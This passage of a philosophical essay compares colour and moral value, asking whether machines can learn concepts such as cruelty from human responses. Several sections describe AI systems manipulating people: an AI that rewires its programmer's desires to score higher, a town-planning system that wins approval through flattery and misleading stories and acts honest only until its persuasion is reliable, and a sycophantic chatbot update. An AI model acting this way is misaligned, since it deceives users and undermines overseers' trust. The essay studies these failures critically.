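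Coyne finds all three roles in published work. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained in this way, is an example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they generally screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. A team at Anthropic that year let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as an example of evidence. The team chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. "Jury learning", also from 2022, is an example of authority. It models every rater separately and leaves the developer to choose which groups will decide a case, and in what proportions.

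OpenAI's hiring rule is the most like a color-vision test of these, because anyone can check whether an applicant agrees with the researchers without knowing who is right. But meeting the 75 percent threshold shows only that raters judge much as the researchers do. A color-vision test would be much less useful if it showed only that applicants saw colors as the laboratory's owner did.

Pipelines often mix the roles. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that raters could interpret these terms according to company policy, their own standards or the community's. If they interpret them differently, they are answering different questions, which Coyne suggests may partly explain why raters often agree so little. A company could also advertise its labels as the judgment of experts or the public after removing the people who disagreed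 with it. It would then appear to have handed over responsibility that it had mostly kept.

Coyne recommends different pipelines for different questions. Experts could check a drug dose, while a sample of the community could judge whether repeating the rude words in a pop song is offensive. Designers could choose the model's tone, and a representative body could decide whether it should take sides in a political controversy. The choice of pipeline depends on what kind of standard applies to each question, which Coyne calls "effectively a metaethical question".

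Cruelty is hard to place in this scheme. Coyne would use extension or authority when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question. But McDowell would say that people can persistently disagree about cruelty while some of them are simply wrong. The developer would need to take a side before writing the job advertisement.

### Imagining it fully

David Lewis's ideal conditions contain no moral terms. He asks what people would desire to desire after imagining something fully. In principle, a psychologist could tell whether someone had vividly imagined a life of solitude without knowing whether solitude is good. Imagining something fully also does not guarantee a correct answer by definition, so Lewis avoids Wright's circle.

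Koons replies that people bring their existing moral commitments to the imagining. A person committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating meat under Lewis's conditions, while someone else might see nothing wrong with killing animals painlessly for food. Lewis can't require the proper commitments without making his account circular. He also can't start with people who have no moral commitments, because their responses would be too crude to settle much. Koons calls the idea of dispositions untouched by upbringing "the myth of the innocent disposition".

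If Koons is right, Lewis avoids circularity but may end up with several groups of judges and no way to rank them. How much this matters depends on how much people would still disagree after imagining the matter fully, which nobody has measured. Some people who eat meat might change their minds after imagining a slaughterhouse from the animal's point of view. Koons's example is plausible, but it doesn't show how common lasting disagreement would be.

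### How people settle disagreements

As Yates summarizes his view, Pettit defines normal conditions by how people resolve disagreements, rather than starting with a list. People who disagree about a color hold back their judgments and look for what went wrong. If disagreements keep arising under yellow lamps, people stop trusting what they see in that light. Normal conditions are those "fit to survive practices of resolving discrepancies". Yates cites an argument by Jussi Haukioja that only this account of normal conditions lets people know basic equations a priori.

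This is promising for machine learning because people leave records of how they settle disagreements. They take back things they said in a rage, and they distrust a judge who owns shares in the company on trial. A machine could learn from such records that anger, self-interest and missing facts tend to spoil moral judgments, even if nobody had defined a good judge. For disputes that people settle in these ways, Pettit does avoid the circularity of describing a good judge in moral terms.

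Some moral disputes continue even when everyone is calm, informed and impartial. One side may call the other callous and be called oversensitive in return. Callousness distorts moral judgment if anything does, but deciding which side is callous means taking a side in the dispute. People may also stop disagreeing for bad reasons. If a household never let its servants speak, its records would show fewer disagreements, and a machine trained on those records might classify the masters' judgments as made under normal conditions.

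### The ideal observer

Another approach is to describe a perfect judge, as Roderick Firth did in his 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, deliberately using no moral terms. Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine them all vividly. The observer has no personal stake in the matter, no passions directed at particular people, and no inconsistent attitudes, but is otherwise a normal human being. Roughly, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. Smith cites Firth's paper as a relative of the dispositional theories in the 1989 symposium by Smith and colleagues.

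The list is hard to justify. Someone who thinks loyalty to friends is an important part of morality may doubt that an observer with no particular attachments could understand it. A different list might produce different verdicts, and choosing between them seems to require a moral view. Koons reports a general form of this objection from Hallvard Lillehammer, which is that a theorist has to explain why responses under these conditions deserve special respect. If the explanation is a fact independent of anyone's responses, the theory is no longer response-dependent at a crucial point. If the explanation relies on further responses, the theorist must explain why those deserve respect, and either never finishes or goes in a circle.

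Jaffro finds the same difficulty in Smith's "fully rational" agents, who might be Kantians, utilitarians, or people mainly concerned with protecting themselves. Suppose you hate your neighbor's garden dwarfs, but believe a fully rational person would want you to keep quiet about it. Your reason might be that the neighbor has a right to the dwarfs, would be very hurt, or would become impossible to live next to. Each reason suggests a somewhat different idea of what a rational person cares about. So even if we describe the ideal observer without moral terms, we rely on moral judgments to choose that description, and the account is still circular.

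Jaffro prefers a more modest use of the idea, in which people check their desires by asking what a *more* rational person would think. Similarly, developers could give raters a fact they lack, or remove a financial interest, and see which of their judgments change. This can expose particular mistakes without settling what a perfect judge would be like.

### Learning who judges well

Perhaps a machine could learn the standards for good judges from the same people who supply the judgments. Some existing methods do part of this. In "constitutional AI", designers write principles and a language model decides whether outputs comply with them. Coyne notes that the model's understanding of a word such as "harmful" comes from its training text, which may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or both. A model could also learn from that text whose opinions about harm people respect.

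Suppose 100 raters split 60 to 40 over whether a certain kind of teasing is cruel, and each trusts only the raters on their own side. A program starts by giving everyone equal weight. In each round, it resets each rater's weight to the share of the total weight held by the people who trust that rater. After one round, the two groups' weights are in the ratio 60 × 0.6 to 40 × 0.4, or 36 to 16, so the larger group's share has risen from 60 to 69 percent. It reaches 77 percent after the next round and eventually nearly 100 percent, though the program has learned nothing about teasing. The result depends entirely on whom the developer happened to hire.

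The same program works much better if people trust judges they don't always agree with. Suppose all 100 raters trust only the same ten people, perhaps because those ten have spent years looking after bullied children. After one round, the ten have all the weight, and their opinion may settle a question that divides everyone else, without anyone having to define a good judge.

This proposal also moves the circularity, because the raters' opinions about good judges are partly moral judgments. But the circularity is a bigger problem for a theory of what makes things cruel than for a machine learning which things are cruel. The machine can learn verdicts about remarks together with verdicts about judges, and use each to correct the other, much as people do. Unlike a color laboratory, though, it cannot test the judges independently of moral opinion. If a whole community mistakes coldness for good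 judgment, its verdicts about remarks and judges may be fully consistent with each other and still be wrong.

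## What happens to values if human responses change?

If everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, Simon Blackburn wrote in 1985, that would do nothing to make it permissible. In a passage that Yates quotes, Blackburn concludes that "it just means that everyone has deteriorated". The objection threatens any theory on which human responses determine what is good. Take a simple equation of this kind:

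*x is good if and only if x would cause moral approval in normal people under normal conditions.*

If normal people came to approve of kicking dogs, the equation would make it good, even though the dogs would suffer as much as before. In *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, Thompson (2006) starts from a similar thought, that slavery was immoral even when many people believed it was permissible and would stay immoral if everyone came to accept it. But Thompson also notes that theories treating moral properties as wholly independent of minds have trouble explaining what those properties are and how anyone could know about them. For this reason, many philosophers have tried to repair the equation instead of giving it up.

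### Fixing the responses

The usual repair is rigidification, which fixes a concept to the responses people actually have now, whatever they may come to have. Yates gives a rigidified equation for red, here slightly simplified:

*x is red if and only if, under actual normal conditions, x would cause red′ sensations in actual normal observers.*

The term red′ ("red prime") stands for the kind of experience people have when they look at ripe tomatoes. Suppose surgeons rewired everyone overnight so that whatever used to cause red′ now caused the experience people used to get from grass, and vice versa. Without the word "actual", the equation implies that grass would then be red, though nothing about the grass had changed. With "actual", grass would still be green and would only look red. Yates doesn't mind saying that grass would be red, but is less sure about saying the same kind of thing about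 moral values.

A rigidified equation for "good" refers to what people as they actually are now would approve of. Kicking dogs then remains bad however people change, because the verdict depends on how people are now. The word "now" is necessary because people who really did come to approve of cruelty would also be actual people.

Rigidification leaves room for moral learning because it fixes people's dispositions, not their present opinions. Someone who has no objection to a farm today, but would object after seeing inside the sheds, already has the disposition to object. If the conditions in the equation include knowing the facts, a person who looks inside discovers something that was already bad.

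The repair has a drawback, because people in the year 2200 who approve of cruelty can also fix "good" to people as they actually are at that time. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, notes that on accounts of this kind a sentence such as "Abortion is wrong" may make different claims at different times, much as "I am here" does when different people say it. When the people of 2200 say that cruelty is good, they may be right in their own sense of "good". We can still say, as Blackburn wanted to, that they have deteriorated, but they can say the same about us.

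Vallentyne mentions a possible solution: tying everyone's use of a moral word to the responses of the people who first used it. This would stop later generations from redefining cruelty. But the first people to use words for right and wrong presumably included many who accepted slavery, so a defender of the proposal would have to show that they would have condemned slavery under the right conditions.

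### Red, bitter, good

In *Red, Bitter, Good* (2003, first published 1998), Railton asks how good the comparison between color and value is. According to Yates, Railton thinks "good" works more like "bitter" or "sweet" than like "red", and so opposes rigidifying it.

*Comparing Sensory Experience Across Individuals* (2000) describes a 1931 laboratory accident in which a researcher named Fox was bottling a chemical called PTC and some of it flew into the air. A colleague remarked on how bitter it was, but Fox tasted nothing. It would be odd to insist that one of them was wrong, since PTC is bitter for the colleague and tasteless for Fox. If everyone's tongue became like Fox's, it seems natural to say that PTC would no longer be bitter, whereas many people think that grass would stay green after the surgery.

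Railton's argument about "good" uses a story about cloning, which Yates retells in simplified form. In the distant future, people reproduce by cloning and no longer attach moral importance to biological kinship. Ed is a clone of Ethan, but the two grew up apart and don't know they are related. They share a taxi with a third passenger, Bill, and Ed would find talking to Bill more fulfilling than talking to Ethan. We may feel that it would be better for Ed to talk to Ethan, his kin. If "good" is fixed to our responses, we have to say that people in Ed's time have become blind to the value of kinship. Railton expects us to find it more plausible that talking to Bill really is better for Ed.

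The equation for "good" would then mention a population, P:

*x is good for P if and only if, under normal conditions, x would cause moral approval in normal members of P.*

As Yates points out, this makes cruelty to animals good for any population whose normal members approve of it, so Blackburn's objection applies again in full.

The two examples may concern different kinds of value. Ed's choice of companion mainly affects Ed and the other passengers, and what makes a conversation fulfilling plausibly depends on what the people having it care about. Cruelty has a victim whose pain doesn't depend on whether onlookers approve. A learner could reasonably treat "a good evening" like "bitter", and update its view when someone's tastes change, without treating "cruel" the same way. It would still have to learn which concepts belong in which group, and people disagree about many of them. For instance,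 some people think the duty to look after one's parents depends on what a society values, while others think a society that abandoned this duty would be wrong to do so.

### Do fixed values still depend on responses?

Vallentyne argues that rigidification makes values too independent of people's responses. Suppose that people as they are now, under the specified conditions, disapprove of exactly those actions that fail to maximize happiness. On a rigid account, wrongness is then the same thing as failing to maximize happiness, so an action that fails to do so would be wrong even in a world where nobody disapproved of it.

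Vallentyne compares this with water. People may first identify water as the clear stuff that they drink and that flows in rivers, but on a well-known view, the word "water" refers to whatever has the same chemical structure as that stuff. If rivers someday ran with a different clear liquid, it would not be water. Similarly, human disapproval picks out a feature of actions, and that feature is wrongness even if people stop disapproving of it. Vallentyne concludes that rigid accounts are "simply a form of objectivism", though they may still explain why this feature and no other counts as wrongness, and how people could discover it.

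A non-rigid account lets values change with people's responses, which leads to what Vallentyne calls the problem of depraved reactions. If a change in the atmosphere made people approve of torture for fun, then on this account torture for fun would become permissible. A theorist can reduce the problem by asking how people in the agent's society would respond if they were fully informed, rational and benevolent. But the more the theorist idealizes these people, the less the answer depends on what they are actually like.

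Vallentyne's conclusion relies on a broad notion of what counts as one feature. People may disapprove of some actions because they cause pain, of others because they deceive someone, and of others because they break a promise. Vallentyne counts "causes pain or deceives or breaks a promise" as a single feature, and treats any two features that necessarily occur together as identical. Someone with a stricter notion could deny that wrongness is identical to such a list. *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties* also opposes identifying response-dependent properties with the features that underlie them. It argues that we should take seriously how English describes blameworthiness or desirability, as a relation to blame or desire.

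On Vallentyne's view, as on Philip Pettit's view of "red", a machine that had identified the feature that people's responses point to could safely ignore later changes in their attitudes. If responses are instead part of what value is, the machine would have to keep consulting someone's responses. In both cases, it would have to start from responses good enough to point to the right feature.

### The Simpsons and a white lie

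To test whether a concept is fixed to people's present responses, philosophers imagine that people were different. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, borrows an example from Gerald Lang about the television series *The Simpsons*. Suppose our sense of humor changed so thoroughly that the show amused nobody. Few people would insist that it was still funny and everyone was missing the joke. López de Sa therefore calls "funny" flexible, and thinks the same obviously goes for "tasty", "comfortable" and "fashionable".

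López de Sa then extends the test to "good". Suppose a friend named Santi tells a lie that we would value on careful reflection, but would not have valued if we had been stricter about honesty. López de Sa's intuition is that if we had been stricter, the lie would not have been good, so "good" is flexible too. López de Sa admits that many people say they don't share this intuition, and offers further arguments meant to make them reconsider. The result probably depends on the example, since flexibility looks plausible for a white lie but monstrous for Blackburn's maltreated animals.

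One of these arguments explains the dilemma that López de Sa posed for John McDowell, who compares values with colors but holds that values *merit* responses. Many philosophers hold that, necessarily, if something is good, we would desire it on suitable reflection, leaving aside weakness of will. If "good" is fixed to our present responses, this link is not necessary, because we might have been people who would not desire good things even on reflection. The comparison with color then fails to explain the link between value and motivation that J. L. Mackie found strange. If "good" is flexible, the link always holds, but only because what is good changes with our responses.

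McDowell accepts the rigid version and says that "as we are" has to include our ability to recognize value. The claim that good things attract us must be restricted in the same way, so people who had lost that ability would not be a counterexample.

This reply is consistent, and it explains what would have gone wrong with people who approved of cruelty. They would have lost an ability, as people do when they go blind. But McDowell gets this result by including the ability to recognize value in his description of the people whose responses count, which brings back Crispin Wright's problem about describing a good judge.

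### Moral twin earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment about a planet much like ours, where people use moral words the same way we do but respond differently. According to Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (2014), they used it to argue against naturalist moral realism, the view that natural facts entail moral facts. Sean Holland used it against dispositional theories of value.

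Yates gives a slightly altered version in which people on Earth judge actions good only if someone does them out of duty, while people on Twin Earth judge them good only if they have good consequences. If each planet's word "good" is fixed to the responses of its own people, the two words refer to different properties. When someone from Earth calls an action good and someone from Twin Earth says it was not, they may both be right. They would only seem to disagree, like an American and an Englishman arguing about whether "football" is played with the feet. Yet people on Earth who disagree about duty and consequences seem to be having a real argument, and it is hard to see why it would stop being real if one of them came from another planet.

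The same question arises for two machines, one trained on each planet's judgments. Suppose a hospital with staff from both planets asks whether a doctor did well to keep a promise to a patient when breaking it would have helped several others. The Earth machine answers yes and the Twin Earth machine answers no. If "did well" means something different on each planet, both answers are correct. But the hospital needs a single policy, and knowing that both answers are correct doesn't help the staff choose one.

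Mark LeBar defends dispositional theories with a reply that Yates finds promising. He argues that the two planets can't differ in their moral facts alone, so they must also differ in some non-moral way, such as in temperament. If this difference doesn't justify the people of Twin Earth in judging as they do, we needn't worry that their judgments differ from ours. If it does, then people with another temperament can have good reasons to approve of different things, and we would be chauvinistic to fix moral value to our own temperament.

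LeBar's reply weakens the case for rigidification. According to LeBar, we should not fix value to our own actual responses when the other side's judgments are justified. We can dismiss unjustified judgments, but we do so because they lack justification, not because they differ from our actual responses. In both cases the important question is whether a response has good reasons behind it, as McDowell said.

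### Two calculators

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar problem in AI design. He imagines that a programmer gives an AI the goal "Do what I want". The AI scores possible futures by how strongly the programmer wants something and how much of it exists. If the programmer weakly wants X and 20 units of X exist, the score is 20. If the programmer strongly wants Y and 30 units of Y exist, the score is 60. A future that contains Y while the programmer wants X scores zero.

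Suppose X is hard to get and Y is iron atoms, which are stable and easy to make. The AI can get a higher score by changing the programmer to strongly want iron atoms and then making a great many of them. It has then given the programmer what they want, in the only sense that matters for its goal.

Yudkowsky considers several fixes and thinks they all fail. If the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants something, it still has a motive to make the programmer want whatever it can most reliably supply. If it isn't allowed to change the programmer at all, it can't talk to the programmer, because talking to people changes them. And if the designers forbid particular methods, the AI has a motive to find ones they overlooked.

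Yudkowsky explains the mistake with two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, an ordinary calculator computes 2 + 3, while a strange one computes what *it will display* when someone presses 2 + 3. The strange calculator would be correct whatever it displayed. An AI that aims at whatever people end up wanting is built like the strange calculator. People asking what they should do are more like the ordinary one. They are asking something like how to keep their friends from harm, how everyone can have more fun, and perhaps a thousand other things, rather than what they will decide.

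On this view, "right" names a fixed question. People may be unable to state it, just as a calculator can't print out its own circuits. Moral arguments can change people's values and even their view of what counts as a moral argument, but all such changes start from the same place. Like rigidification, this view implies that forcibly altering people's brains does not change the question they were asking before.

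The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments where each person's question comes from. If someone's preferences change, did they mean something different by "should" before and after, or were they mistaken either before or after? Does it matter whether the change came from better information? The analogy with arithmetic doesn't answer this. We can tell that a calculator has broken because we know independently what 2 + 3 is, but when a moral argument changes someone's mind, we have no such check on whether they have worked out more of the original question or started asking a new one.

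Another commenter imagined that someone had reprogrammed everybody to like murder, both as murderers and as victims, and asked whether an AI should then follow the old preferences or the new ones. Someone else replied that the AI should restore people's old preferences, since the moral arguments of people who like murder don't deserve a hearing. In a further comment, someone asked whether a person from 1800 would have been right to dismiss modern arguments against slavery in the same way.

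People also sometimes change their own desires to make them easier to satisfy. Another commenter gave the example of people who study ascetic philosophies and learn to live simply. Nobody thinks that all of these people have been tricked. Unlike Yudkowsky's programmer, they choose the change themselves and can explain what they hope to gain by it.

### Responses that an AI system can change

Research suggests that human preferences are much less stable than the sensitivity of the eye. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review a large body of this work in *Constructive Alignment*. In large surveys, values differ between generations, and the differences are linked to how economically secure people were. Hunger and arousal change how patient people are and what risks they take. After choosing between two options, people often come to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their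 first preference was weak or uncertain.

Even asking a question can change the answer. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favored a medical treatment when told how many patients would survive, but not when told how many would die, although the probabilities were the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for a preference influences how that preference forms. This also applies when developers collect ratings to train AI systems.

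AI systems now take part in this process on a large scale. Kanwal and Tran mention people who become emotionally dependent on AI therapists and AI romantic partners, and video recommendations that can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. They also cite an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged particular pairs of people in a network to cooperate, which raised cooperation in the whole group. Most of the research they review concerns people, tools and media in general. It strongly supports the claim that preferences can change through interaction, but it is much weaker evidence about how far a particular chatbot changes anyone's deeper values, which they describe as relatively persistent.

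A system can also learn to please people without changing what they value. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users had rated responses honestly, and the system learned from their ratings that people approve of agreement. If flattery also makes people more confident in their existing opinions, the next ratings will come from people the system has already influenced.

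Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should therefore stop treating preferences as a fixed target and instead regulate how AI systems influence them over time. They want people to endorse the changes in their preferences on reflection, base them on good information and be protected from manipulation. These aims are sensible, but each requires a judgment about which influences are good.

### One hundred people and three options

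To see why counting responses doesn't supply that judgment, suppose an AI system advises a town of 100 people that has to choose one of three plans for an empty piece of land. The system can predict how many people approve of each plan now and how many would approve of it later.

| Plan | Approve now | Approve later | What happens in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 70 | Nothing |
| Y | 20 | 95 | The system persuades people with flattery and misleading stories |
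| Z | 30 | 90 | People learn the relevant facts |

A system that scores plans by present approval recommends X. It has no reason to manipulate people or to tell them the facts, although 90 of them would approve of Z if they knew the facts. A system that scores plans by later approval recommends Y and uses the flattery and the stories, after which it can truthfully report that 95 percent of the town is satisfied.

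The second system might behave well for a while. Suppose its persuasion either works completely, so that 95 people approve of Y, or fails, so that only 20 do. If it works with probability p, the expected approval is 95p + 20(1 − p), which is more than 90 only when p is above about 0.93. Below that, the system would recommend Z and teach people the facts. It would switch to Y as soon as its persuasion became reliable enough, but until then observers might conclude that it valued honesty.

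Neither system distinguishes persuasion from learning. In both, approval rises by 75 people in one case and by 60 in the other, but the numbers don't show which rise came from better understanding. Rigidification alone doesn't help, because people as they are now are disposed to approve of Z after learning the facts and also to approve of Y after hearing the stories. To get the right answer, the equation has to count the first response and ignore the second.

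A third system could do this by asking what the present townspeople would approve of if they knew the facts and nobody had manipulated them. If knowing the facts would leave approval of X at 70 and approval of Y at 20, this system recommends Z. Its designers would have to tell it what counts as manipulation, though. Lying clearly counts. It is less clear whether a system manipulates people by telling them only true things but picking the ones most likely to move them, or by showing them a distressing film about what happens if they choose wrongly. On David Lewis's theory, people find out what is valuable by imagining it vividly, so vividness alone can't be a sign of manipulation.

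The system could also tell people how it had changed their minds and see whether they changed them back. If support for Y fell to 40 once people heard about the flattery, while support for Z stayed at 90, that would be good evidence that only the change in support for Z was learning. This test needs no theory of value, and developers could run it on a real system. But it would fail if the system were skillful enough to persuade people not to mind what it had done. Asking permission beforehand would be safer in that respect, because the system would not yet have influenced the people it asked. However, some of them would refuse to hear unwelcome facts, and the system would then have only their uninformed approval of X.

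### Why color can use a frozen standard

Color scientists have had a frozen standard since 1931, and it has caused little trouble. People's eyes have hardly changed since then, so the old curves still predict most color matches well. Using the standard, for example to make paint, doesn't change people's eyes either.

If human eyes did change, the standard would soon stop predicting which colors people see as matching. In the toy eye described earlier, making receptor B slightly more sensitive was enough to stop two lights from matching. Manufacturers would get complaints about paints that matched according to the standard but not to customers' eyes, and color scientists would presumably collect new matches and publish new curves. As long as the new eyes could distinguish as many lights as the old ones, nobody would have grounds for saying that human vision had deteriorated. So although the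 standard for color matching is fixed in practice, scientists would be willing to update it however human responses changed.

Blackburn's objection implies that a standard for cruelty should not follow human responses in this way. But freezing the responses of a particular year would be much riskier for cruelty than for color. In 1931, British law still punished sex between men, and a machine that learned its values from a representative sample of the public that year would probably have approved of the punishment.

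## Can a learner without human responses acquire the concept?

An AI system can read thousands of accounts of cruelty, but it may be an outsider to human feeling, much as a person blind from birth is an outsider to color. Some philosophers have argued that an outsider could never learn to apply a word like "cruel" to new cases, because cruel acts have nothing in common that an outsider could detect. Color is a good test of this argument because the lights people call red have little in common physically, and people who have never seen red still know a great deal about it.

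### What do cruel acts have in common?

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell argued against the idea that calling an act cruel can be separated into noticing a feature the act has regardless of how anyone responds to it and taking an attitude toward it. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* that if this idea were right, people could master the descriptive part of such a concept without evaluating anything.

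McDowell answered that there may be no such feature. Even if someone listed cruel acts forever, describing each without evaluative terms, there might be no way to group just those acts together except by calling them cruel. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from Margaret Little and Simon Kirchin. Little observes that a person can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone sensitive or leaving a friend off a party guest list, while causing pain with a spinal tap need not be cruel. Kirchin imagines a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it may be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may still be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. Further facts could keep changing the verdict indefinitely.

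Simon Blackburn named this alleged lack of a pattern "shapelessness". According to Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, if cruel acts shared a non-evaluative pattern, an outsider could detect it and mimic the way insiders use the word "cruel" without engaging with their evaluations. Roberts finds it implausible that anyone could do this, and suggests that the outsider would fail because there is no pattern to detect.

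Philosophers widely accept that if one act is cruel and another isn't, the two must also differ in some other way. McDowell argued that values could still be shapeless if this is true, but he did not claim to have proved that they are. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone defend is that value is shapeless for all we know.

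Shapelessness is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that "good" doesn't mean the same as any descriptive word. Suppose that all pleasant things are good and nothing else is. "Good" still wouldn't mean "pleasant", and a person could understand the word while denying that only pleasant things are good. But an outsider who could detect pleasure would be able to pick out every good thing. To show that an outsider couldn't do this, shapelessness has to be true of the good things themselves, whatever the word means.

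### Learning from a finite number of examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to arguments of this kind in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They begin with an example in which we hear that someone broke a promise and judge the action wrong. We then learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and we decide the action was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first view. Each time we change our moral judgment, we do so because we have learned a plain fact.

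People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to actions that nobody has discussed with them. According to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, they could do this only if they had picked up some pattern in the examples. Suppose a child has heard many acts called cruel or not cruel and now judges ten new ones. A child who guessed would agree with an adult on all ten about once in a thousand tries, since there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of yes-or-no answers. Children who have learned the word do far better, so something must be guiding them.

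McDowell can agree that something guides them and say that it is cruelty, a similarity people can see only once they share the outlook. The three philosophers also argue that a predicate must apply to things because of how those things are. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, does not find this argument compelling and thinks there is some good reason to believe in shapelessness. If "how things are" includes being cruel, the argument doesn't show that there is a pattern an outsider could use.

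However, two children might agree about new cases because they respond alike, as two friends laugh at the same jokes. The pattern that unites the cases would then lie partly in the children. Their brains are finite physical things, so a scientist could in principle describe, without using moral terms, the process that leads from hearing about an act to calling it cruel. The description would be useless as a definition of cruelty, but it would be enough to predict the children's answers, including their mistakes.

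So even if shapelessness is true, it does not follow that an outsider must fail to predict insiders, because the outsider can study the insiders as well as the acts. Roberts's conclusion is much more secure for an outsider who sees only a list of acts described in neutral terms.

### Horses and pain

Väyrynen objects instead that values are not special in this respect. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" or "red" in other terms. Väyrynen holds that "painful" isn't an evaluative word, yet anyone who wants to say which things are painful seems to need the concept of pain. Biologists who study the form of organisms group structures by their role in development, and these categories may have no equivalent at the level of genes and molecules. For example, an organism may develop normally after losing a gene but not after losing a small group of cells.

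If so, the examples of cruelty and kindness show at most that nobody can state what falls under these concepts without using them. McDowell might welcome the comparison. He thought that even continuing a number series depends on inclinations people acquire when someone teaches them the rule, and that an outsider to the practice could not grasp the rule independently.

Neural networks learn to label photographs of horses from examples, without a definition, so a learner may be able to find what a set of things has in common even if people can't say what it is. But horses resemble each other whether or not anyone looks at them. This success might not carry over to concepts whose instances are alike only in how people respond to them, and color is closer to that kind of concept.

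### Is green a natural category?

Philosophers often use green as their example of a natural category and contrast it with "grue," a category invented by Nelson Goodman. In Pruss's (2014) version, from *Induction, naturalness and physicalism*, something is grue if it is green and the year is before 3000, or blue and the year is 3000 or later. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits both words equally well. Yet we expect emeralds to be green in 3000. A standard explanation is that "green" comes closer than "grue" to the real divisions in nature.

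Pruss (2021) casts doubt on this. Objects can emit light as well as reflect it, and the two colors can differ. A red LED, for example, may look white when switched off. A physical definition of "green" would have to combine emission and reflection under normal conditions, and describing those conditions would take many words. It is much easier to define "emissively black", which applies to anything that emits no visible light, including emeralds. Pruss then uses simple terms of this kind to build a new concept that switches over in 2100, as "grue" does in 3000. If a short physical definition were all that made a category natural, a bizarre concept like that might count as more natural than "green".

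Whether a category is useful also depends on the world the learner lives in. The blog post *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* describes a planet with several green suns, some of them always visible, and a blue sun that rises and sets. Emeralds there glow green all the time and sapphires glow blue. Diamonds glow green when only the green suns are up and blue once the blue sun rises, so people there would find the word "grue" useful.

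One reader of the post objected that color was a poor example of a natural category, and asked whether the author would be as comfortable using "bitter" or "soothing". Another replied that anyone can define red without mentioning people, as light with a pronounced peak around 700 nanometers. An astronomer might call a distant star red on that basis, even if its light were too faint for any human eye. The objector answered that the definition fails for most things people call red. In one pair of pictures, pixels with the same value look blue in one scene and yellow in the other. Anyone who wanted a physical definition that matched what people see would "have to basically reimplement the human visual system".

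The objector was right about the everyday word, and metamers support the objection, since lights with quite different spectra can look the same shade of red. But reimplementing the relevant part of the visual system is more feasible than it sounds. The standard observer models color matching with three curves, and a machine can learn to account for the effect of the surrounding scene from pictures and people's answers. In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) argue that shared mechanisms of perception help explain why different languages divide up colors so consistently. A machine that has modeled the eye therefore already has part of what it needs to learn color words.

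The category "green" would be useless to a machine that studied only light, but it is very useful to one that has to predict what people will say, buy or stop their cars for, because those behaviors depend partly on how people see. In this sense the category is natural for any learner whose environment includes people, even one that has never seen anything.

### People who have never seen color

John Locke thought that words could not give a blind man the idea of scarlet. *Aligning sensations* quotes his story of a studious blind man who announced one day that he finally understood scarlet, which he said was "like the sound of a trumpet."

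Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested a version of Locke's view in 2021, with 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the three experiments. In one, participants named a common color for each of 54 objects and judged whether two objects of the same kind would probably be the same color. Some objects were natural, such as strawberries. The artificial ones included objects whose color serves a purpose, such as stop signs, and objects whose color doesn't, such as books.

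Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But the two groups had similar views about which kinds of objects vary in color. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same color, and thought this less likely for two books.

A second experiment tested whether participants were only repeating what they had heard about familiar objects. The researchers described invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem used for power and a yellow device that sprays chemicals around the house. Participants guessed how likely it was that the next object of each kind would be the same color. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers.

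The researchers also asked why things have the colors they do. About a third of each group said natural objects just are that way, and a similar share mentioned a process such as photosynthesis. For artificial objects whose color serves a function, about half of each group cited convention, and a quarter said the color makes the object easier to see. Bedny, quoted in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), concluded: "Talking to people conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts."

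Locke's followers would predict the opposite, that a blind person could memorize that bananas are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding. The result is probably explained by how people talk. They seldom say what color a banana is, but the reasons for colors connect with many other things they discuss. With only 39 participants the percentages are rough, but the gap for bananas is very large.

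Blind people also know a good deal about how colors are related. According to *Consensus Paper*, many can say that red is closer to orange than to green, and know that people think of colors as forming a circle. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who went blind early in life even consider red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

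But blind people may use their knowledge of color differently. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants were good at naming the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color when sorting them into groups. That seems sensible, since they don't use color to find a lemon in a bowl. It also shows that a learner can know a distinction well without treating it as important.

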